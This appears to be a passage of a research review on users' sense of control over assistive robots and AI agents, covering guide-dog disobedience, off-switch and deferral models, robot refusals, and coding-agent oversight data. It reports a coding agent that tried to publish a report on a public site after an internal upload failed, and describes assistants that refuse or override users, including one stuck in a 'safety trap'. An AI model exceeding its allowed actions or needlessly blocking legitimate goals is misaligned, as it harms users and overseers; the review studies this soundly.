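When an outsider was in charge, whether the robot acted by itself made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep a strong sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. That overstates the result, since 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. The description of the robot that learns from its user also included a controller that let the user take over if unsatisfied, while the description of the manufacturer's robot did not, so participants may have valued the controller more than the teaching.

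For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the two robots that act by themselves. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, they most often ranked the robot they controlled themselves first, though some liked the idea of a hired professional because it kept a human involved. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. This makes sense for users who can control the robot well, but some participants worried that they couldn't, and directly controlling a robot that handles medicine may be riskier for someone with a poor signal.

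### Control without commands

Gupta and colleagues argue that users can feel in control without giving any commands, if a robot responds to what they naturally do. They reanalysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots. One used sensors in glasses to detect chewing, speech and head movements, and waited to offer the next bite until the wearer seemed ready. The other watched the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusted how fast and how close it brought the food. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments.

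Most people who commented on the robots' responsiveness linked it to feeling in control. One of the two people with impairments said, "I'm in control of the meal". Users of the glasses also liked being able to talk during a meal without having to signal for every bite.

People felt less in control when the robot misread them. One person complained that it sometimes didn't detect that they were still chewing, and some felt they had to sit unnaturally still. A few preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouth, because they knew exactly how to make it act. With the glasses, someone who wanted to delay a bite for no visible reason had to find a way to influence the robot, such as pretending to chew.

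This is weaker evidence than a comparison of ratings would be, because one researcher per robot sorted the comments into themes and some of the authors had helped to build the robots. But the users of the glasses had reason to feel in control, since their chewing and talking determined when the next bite came.

### When the feeling misleads

In other cases, the feeling has little to do with actual control. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had people press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. The researchers told them that in some trials, 86% of the total, the circle would stop by itself whatever they did. In half of those trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. Participants felt more responsible for stopping the circle when it flashed, although the flash had no effect on where it stopped.

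A designer could use the same trick to make an autonomous device feel more obedient, by adding a click or a light for every command. This would be a poor idea where a person has to supervise the device and answer for its failures, because they would feel responsible for actions they could not have changed. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* singles out this situation as needing particular care. Ueda and colleagues mention a proposal that operators take over badly when automation fails partly because they have lost the sense of agency. Even if that is right, a click or a light would restore only the feeling, without telling operators what the machine was doing or giving them back skills they had lost.

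People can misjudge how much control they have even when nobody is deceiving them. If a kitchen robot always brings tea and its owner always wants tea, the robot never surprises the owner, so the comparator model predicts that the owner won't feel a loss of control. But the owner's empowerment is zero, and they won't notice their lack of influence until the first day they want coffee.

People can also feel less in control than they are. The exoskeleton users had chosen the timing of every push and could have changed it again with the thumbstick, but they still felt that much of the movement was not theirs.

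Experimenters could detect both kinds of error by measuring actual control alongside the ratings. For example, they could ask participants to switch to a different cup halfway through a reach and time how long the arm takes to follow. If the arm hardly responds but participants still rate their control highly, they are mistaking agreement for control. Users can run a cruder version at home by occasionally steering the wrong way on purpose, somewhere safe.

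## Should an assistant ever refuse or override an instruction?

Guide dog handlers regularly give a wrong command on purpose. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from a guide-dog school, describes the drill. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches, then says "Forward" just before it passes in front of them. If the dog stays put, the handler gently praises it. If it starts to move, the handler pulls back on the harness and says "No, watch!" Once the car has gone, the handler checks the road again and repeats the command, this time intending the dog to go.

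Trainers call this skill intelligent disobedience, and it is part of a guide dog's job. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* gives another example, in which the dog refuses a command to step off an empty subway platform. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds the example of refusing to board a bus across a wide gap.

### Why people accept it from a dog

A guide dog has plenty of agency, but its authority to override its handler is mostly limited to safety. According to the Australian health site Better Health Channel, the handler decides when to cross the road, and the dog disobeys if it spots a hazard that the handler has not heard. The dog has no say in where they go or whether the trip is a good idea.

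A handler also needs about two weeks of training with a new dog, and Pilot Dogs recommends repeating the drill with the car on every walk if possible. Handlers who say "Forward" while already stepping into the street teach the dog that they want instant obedience, and it stops checking for cars. Too much practice can instead make the dog "stick" at kerbs, in which case the handler stops the drill for a few days. Mathewson and colleagues use a person and a guide dog to illustrate shared agency, and the pair's constant adjustment is a good example of communicative capital that needs upkeep.

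Finally, control returns to the handler within seconds. The refusal leaves them both on the kerb, and the handler gives the next command.

Pilot Dogs warns that guide dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are, so nobody can guarantee that a dog will respond correctly. The handler remains responsible for judging when it is safe to enter the street.

### Five steps to a refusal

Only about 2% of blind people in the United States work with a guide dog, and it costs over $50,000 to breed, raise, train and place one. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) therefore proposes building a robot that could do the same work, including disobeying its handler, and divides the decision to disobey into five steps.

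Suppose a blind person is walking to a pharmacy across the road, and their guide robot has stopped at the kerb because a car is coming. The person has not heard the car and says "hop up", the usual command for getting a stalled guide dog to move.

1. **Standing goals.** The robot always has the goal of keeping its handler safe, and it needs to know what it can do to achieve this, such as how hard it can brake.
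2. **Current goal.** The robot works out that the handler wants to reach the pharmacy. This is the same problem of goal inference that a shared-control robot arm faces.
3. **Inferred plan.** There may be several crossings nearby. The robot works out that the handler means to use this one, now.
4. **Consistency check.** The plan would put the handler in front of the car, so it conflicts with the standing goal.
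5. **Mediation.** The robot decides what to do about the conflict. It can wait for the car to pass or lead the handler to another crossing.

A car detector and a brake could stop the handler without identifying the handler's goal or plan. Mirsky and Stone would not call that intelligent disobedience, and for the same reason they exclude a wheelchair that only keeps its user from hitting a wall. A robot that has identified both the goal and the plan can offer another way to the pharmacy instead of just refusing.

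It also lets the robot object earlier. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a handler who asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing they cannot safely use. The robot could suggest another route before they reach it. This is more helpful than refusing at the kerb, but the robot has to guess where the handler will go next. A robot that refused the turn outright would have a much broader veto than a guide dog.

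### How far disobedience can go

Mirsky also sets out six levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale for self-driving vehicles, and describes what disobedience would mean at each.

| Level | What the assistant does by itself | What disobedience would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a fixed routine | None, though a fault can look like it |
| 1 | Supports what the human does | Offers a correction or interrupts unprompted |
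| 2 | Handles well-defined subtasks | Ignores a command, as when a guide dog refuses to cross |
| 3 | Works alone in some conditions | Takes control for a while, as when a guide dog pulls its handler around an obstacle |
| 4 | Works alone within constraints, unless a human steps in | Breaks a constraint, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire |
| 5 | Works alone in all conditions | Rejects its mission |

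Mirsky's levels are not entirely consistent. At level 1, the user decides whether to accept a correction, but one of her examples is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. At level 5, an assistant disobeys by rejecting the mission, although she assumes that every assistant above level 0 stays committed to it.

The guide dog stops being a useful precedent at level 4 of the scale. People can accept a dog's refusals because they know its limits, whereas disobedience at level 4 consists of breaking such limits. Mirsky notes that disobedience at levels 4 and 5 is uncommon in current systems, and she recommends starting with clearly defined boundaries and leaving ultimate control with the human designers. That protects the public from a badly behaved robot, but it doesn't put the person using the robot in control.

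### The case for deferring

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. Doing so is equally likely to be worth +10 to its owner, by clearing clutter, or −20, by losing an important document, and only the owner can tell which. If the robot throws them out without asking, the average result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it asks and the owner always answers correctly, it throws the papers out only when they are clutter, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5.

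Owners make mistakes, though. If *e* is the probability that the owner gives the wrong answer, a good clear-out goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

value of deferring = 0.5 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 20 × *e* = 5 − 15*e*

Deferring is better than doing nothing as long as *e*, the owner's error rate, is below one third. Deferring is worth 3.5 if the owner is wrong 10% of the time and −1 if the owner is wrong 40% of the time.

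The balance changes if the robot has good reason to think the papers are rubbish.

| Chance that throwing them out is right | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is best if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 − 15*e* | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right should overrule an owner who is wrong 5% of the time, provided the 99% is accurate. If the robot's true chance of being right is 50%, it loses 5 points on average each time it acts, and its misplaced confidence also stops it from asking the owner, the only person who could correct it.

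*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, announce its plan and let a human switch it off, or switch itself off. The paper proves that if the human always chooses correctly, announcing the plan is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's choice helps because it carries information about whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it enabled.

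The argument for deferring to a human weakens as the human becomes less reliable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For adults, the analysis assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Under that assumption, an owner who wrongly kept the worthless papers 27% of the time would wrongly throw out the important ones only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 2.5, compared with about 1 if both error rates were 27%.

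### When the assistant has the missing information

The owner of the papers has information the robot lacks, but at the kerb the robot has detected a car that the handler has not heard.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way, but the operator on the floor can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe grab is worth +430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects an average of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall.

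If the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she treats the question as a warning and stops the robot. The pair then lose 100 instead of an expected 840. A guide dog's refusal is informative for the same reason, but if the dog refused to move at every kerb, its refusals would be useless as warnings. Tong's analysis of repeated rounds suggests that an operator can learn what the robot's questions mean from the outcomes and from when it asks.

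Tong's operator keeps the final decision, but in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), the assistant has a veto. The human proposes moves, and the assistant either carries them out or refuses, which leaves everything as it was. The assistant can recognise harmful moves, while the human can only recognise moves that reach the goal. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the pair will reach the goal if a safe path exists and both play optimally, even though the human can't override a refusal.

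If no safe path exists, the pair are in what the paper calls a safety trap. The assistant keeps refusing harmful moves, so the human stays safe but never reaches the goal. The model's scoring makes this worse, because the assistant earns a point for every harmful command it blocks and nothing for reaching the goal, so the scoring favors staying in the trap. The model also assumes that the assistant never misjudges a danger and that the surroundings never change. Real roads are easier because they do change, and a command that was harmful becomes safe once the car has passed.

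### When the assistant second-guesses what the human wants

A guide dog can refuse to walk in front of a car without doubting what its handler wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a bolder kind of disobedience, in which the robot concludes that an order is not what the person really wants.

Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders from someone who sometimes makes mistakes. From all the orders so far, the robot estimates how much the person cares about each feature of the options, such as price or quality. It then picks the option that scores best on this estimate, whether or not the person ordered it. They proved that if the robot's model is right, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. It should obey every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

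The robot can do better than the person because mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. Suppose someone has ordered the cheapest coffee 19 times and then orders the most expensive one. The robot treats this as a slip and buys the cheapest coffee. The more mistakes people make, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

But the expensive coffee might be a birthday present, and the robot's model may have no feature for birthdays. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

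Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether any preferences its model allows could have made that order the best choice. If it often finds none, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise. But it would not catch the birthday present, because a taste for expensive coffee, which the model allows, would easily explain a single expensive order.

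They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The guide robot has a stronger case for disobeying than the shopping robot, because the handler would almost certainly agree if they knew about the car. The coffee buyer already knows everything relevant, including something the shopping robot doesn't.

### Control that disappears in a disagreement

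Even a well-founded override takes control away from the user during a disagreement, which is the only time control matters. A robot can carry out 99% of its user's commands and seem obedient while refusing every command it disagrees with, which leaves the user with no control whenever they disagree.

Potential users seem to care whether an assistant can override them. The visually impaired participants in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted full control over the robot. Volunteers who tested the guide robot described in *BUDD-e* (2025) liked that it didn't make unexpected decisions of its own, which guide dogs sometimes do. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that intelligent disobedience can conflict with a handler's autonomy, but still want the robot to make the final decision in specific dangerous situations.

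One way to limit the loss is to let the assistant refuse but not substitute an action of its own. A robot that won't cross the road leaves its handler free to choose another route, ask a passer-by or wait, whereas one that drags them to a different crossing makes the choice for them. But refusing can also do harm. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn although its passenger urgently needs to get to a hospital.

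The assistant can also explain its refusals. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that it should always give reasons, so that the user can judge whether the refusal is right. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, read scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky command, then rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused and suggested a safer alternative. But every robot that refused gave a reason, so the ratings don't show how much the reasons helped. They also don't show how people react to a mistaken refusal, when an explanation would matter most.

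The third safeguard is to let the human reverse the decision. Slavkovik and colleagues would allow this when only the user is in danger, but not when other people are, since they haven't agreed to the risk. Slavkovik and colleagues would also let users insist on illegal or unethical actions, such as the taxi's U-turn, if those users understand what they are doing and accept liability for it.

Their rules class danger to the user as something the user may accept, yet list the guide dog's crossing among the cases where the human should have no choice. One way to resolve this inconsistency is to ask what the handler knows. A handler who has heard about the car and still wants to cross is taking a risk, and may endanger the driver as well. But repeating the command should not count as a decision to go ahead if the handler hasn't heard about the car, because they haven't accepted any risk.

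### When there is no time to discuss it

A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 56 metres during a four-second explanation. *Force-Compliance MPC and Robot-User CBFs for Interactive Navigation and User-Robot Safety* (2025) describes a six-legged guide robot that takes commands from the user's pushes and pulls because speech is less suitable for navigating in real time. Spoken explanations from the robot would have the same limitation. A tug on the harness can quickly signal "stop", but it can't convey the reason.

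Letting the handler reverse the refusal fails too, because it depends on the handler having heard the explanation. If the handler repeats "hop up" before learning about the car, they know no more than they did the first time. A robot that obeyed the second command would only delay the accident by a second or so.

Refusing to move works at the kerb, where standing still is safe and the handler can hear the explanation afterwards, but it may not be enough in the middle of the road. Pilot Dogs says that a dog may stop suddenly or take a few steps back if a car unexpectedly crosses its path. A robot would also have to choose how to move, possibly against the handler's pull. The handler can't supervise that choice as it happens, so they can only decide beforehand which emergencies justify it, practise the response somewhere safe, and ask for the reason once they are across.

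## What changes when the assistant is a software agent?

A software agent is a program built on a language model that can run code, edit files and browse the web to carry out a request. Someone steering a robot arm sends commands continuously and watches each one take effect, but a programmer using a software agent can type "make the export work for customers with two addresses", go to lunch, and come back to a finished change spread over a dozen files.

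Language can carry far more information than two muscle signals. Choosing one of 24 grips takes less than five bits, whereas ten words from a vocabulary of a thousand equally likely ones carry about 100. But the work has grown even more, because the finished change may involve hundreds of decisions that the programmer never mentioned, such as what to do when the second address is empty. The programmer also has to judge the result instead of the movements. Anyone can see a prosthetic hand crushing a cup, but checking code can take as much knowledge as writing it.

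### How long the tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for the company's own Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an update in November 2026 added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

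ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the pace of growth hardly depends on how one treats the human completion times. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

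A model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so the director still has to check whether each result is correct. Automatic tests can do much of this checking for code, but not for work that depends on judgement, where models are also weaker. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

People do not necessarily leave an agent alone for as long as it could manage. Anthropic analysed the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn, from the user's prompt until the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that was up from 25 minutes about three months before. (An agent can do hours of human work in minutes, so these figures don't contradict METR's.)

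### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent's autonomy by what it leaves the user to do. Its hypothetical example is one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, handling a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on request | Plans and runs the whole project |
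| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of it | Edits the plan, changes the agent's work, takes over any part |
| Consultant | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone except for passwords, dead ends and consequential actions | Accepts or rejects what the agent proposes |
| Observer | Works alone and finds a way around every obstacle | Reads the log and can shut the agent down |

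The difference between a consultant and an approver can be slight. The agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, but shows an approver a format it has already picked.

Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. They separate autonomy from agency, too. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency in their sense, even if it runs unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. This is compatible with the definition Pilarski and colleagues use, since tools help an agent achieve goals, although none of their five attributes covers tools.

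Their proposed test of autonomy is less successful at separating autonomy from ability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes a set score. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. An agent that makes every decision by itself but gets many of them wrong would therefore receive a low autonomy rating because of its poor ability. The roles themselves have proved useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents, adopts them and requires stricter controls at the higher levels.

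### What workers asked for

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) classify tasks by how much they involve the human. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where the agent handles a task alone, through H3, where human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Between January and May 2025 they surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations, and asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks.

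H3 was the most common level in 47 of the occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They chose the same level for 27% and a lower one for the rest.

Shao and colleagues present these as the levels workers desire, but the survey asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". The answer is a prediction about what AI can do, so workers who think an agent is unreliable will rate the need for collaboration as high, whatever they would prefer. A separate question gives better evidence of what workers want, because it asked how much they would like an AI system to do the task for them completely. The average answer was above the midpoint for 46% of tasks, mostly because workers hoped to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, it was above the midpoint for only 17%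 of tasks. One worker in that field was happy to use AI for research but added, "I create my design by myself."

Both sets of ratings predate the agents of 2026. The experts already placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents, and would probably place more there now. Workers who have since used stronger agents may have changed their minds in either direction.

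The scale also measures less than its name suggests. Someone who spends the day typing in passwords and solving login puzzles for an agent directs nothing, but the task would be near H5 because that person is essential to the agent's work.

### The five attributes in a coding agent

Claude Code has most of the attributes that Pilarski and colleagues count as agency. It is a mechanism, since a trained model turns the text it has received into the next action, though with some randomness. It adapts during a session, because a correction in one message changes what it does next. The model doesn't normally learn from the session, so lasting adaptation depends on written notes that the agent loads the next time. These notes are a convenient form of communicative capital because a person can read them, correct them, or give them to a different agent. A person can't do any of this with what a prosthetic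 arm has learned about its user's muscles.

A software agent also pursues goals, sometimes too persistently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it.

At other times the agent does consider what its user wants. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. The evidence is weakest for the remaining attribute, modelling the user as someone who adapts, which Anthropic's measurements don't test. Such an agent might notice that its user had stopped reading long plans and shorten them, or explain a repair so that the user could do it next time.

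The agent scores four points, or five on a generous reading, counting one point per attribute. The score is the same whether the user approves every command or none, because the approval setting changes only the agent's autonomy.

### Approving less, interrupting more

When Anthropic collected its data on autonomy, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned the prompts off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

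Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. Users who must approve every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so interrupting matters mainly to people who have turned off approval prompts. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

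The rise in interruptions is also small. A typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). At those rates, experienced users interrupt about once every three sessions instead of once every five, while someone who turns off the prompts gives up as many as 40 checks per session. The technology news site The Decoder likewise concluded that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

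But those 40 checks may not have been very useful. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. In August 2026, it replaced the prompts with an automated check as the default on several plans, so the figures on experience describe an older default. Still, the decline is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, since nearly every prompt is harmless.

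Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents. In about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users seem to direct the work where their knowledge counts most. But this direction fails when the danger lies in how the agent carries out the plan. No plan would have mentioned publishing the report on a public site, because the agent came up with that step only after the upload failed.

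The agent has also taken over some of the supervision. It stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic can't tell whether it stops at the right moments. Humans were involved in at most 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's general programming interface, and at most 67% on complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot.

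The user's expertise seems to matter a good deal. A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, which could be accounting rather than programming. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. However, the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and users may seem more expert when the work is going well.

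### Does the pair beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of whether people and AI achieve more together. It combines 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

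On average, the human-assistant pairs did better than the people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, person or assistant, working alone (g = −0.23).

The average combines two opposite results. The pair did better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows how this can happen.

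| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know birds can tell when the AI misidentifies one, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell when the AI is wrong, so they sometimes overrule correct advice. This would also explain why showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, since neither gives people the knowledge they lack.

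The type of task also mattered. Pairs showed a loss when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when creating something, such as a text or image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

These averages are a poor guide to how well a programmer will work with a 2026 agent. The AI systems studied are old, and in more than 95% of cases the system gave advice and the human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance, which is closer to how people use coding agents, and their results were inconclusive. The finding about relative ability is more likely to apply to agents, because its probable cause doesn't depend on the technology. If it does apply, people directing agents will increasingly hinder them on tasks where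 the agents have become more capable than they are, and will contribute most where the agents' judgement is still poor.

Combining opinions differently can avoid the problem. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because doctors and AI systems make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. The people in such a group don't have to know when to trust the AI, but they don't direct it either, and voting works much better for choosing a diagnosis than for writing a program.

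### How much faster are developers?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly assigned whether the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

That result no longer describes current tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants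 held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

One developer in the trial avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer doesn't submit that one task, the trial will show no effect.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates, and participants in the first trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded. Both could be true, since someone might use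 AI to quickly build a data dashboard that they would never have bothered to build by hand. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value.

More recent evidence is hard to assess. Newsroom America reports that a November 2026 METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

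### Finishing the task without learning it

All these figures measure what people produce while they have the assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, also tested what people could do afterwards without it. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

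The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (out of 27) and was not significantly faster. All of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an agent. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

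Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
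| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. But the table casts doubt on the idea that using AI must leave people without the skill. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored far higher.

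Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users of an agent don't even have to compose questions. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts, or whether people would catch up once they needed the library regularly. It also doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, a possibility the colonoscopy study raised for doctors.

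Other trials suggest that it matters who does the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The AI in the second trial coached people who still did the work themselves. A programmer can use a coding agent in a similar way by writing the difficult part first and asking the agent to criticise it, though the agent then saves less time.
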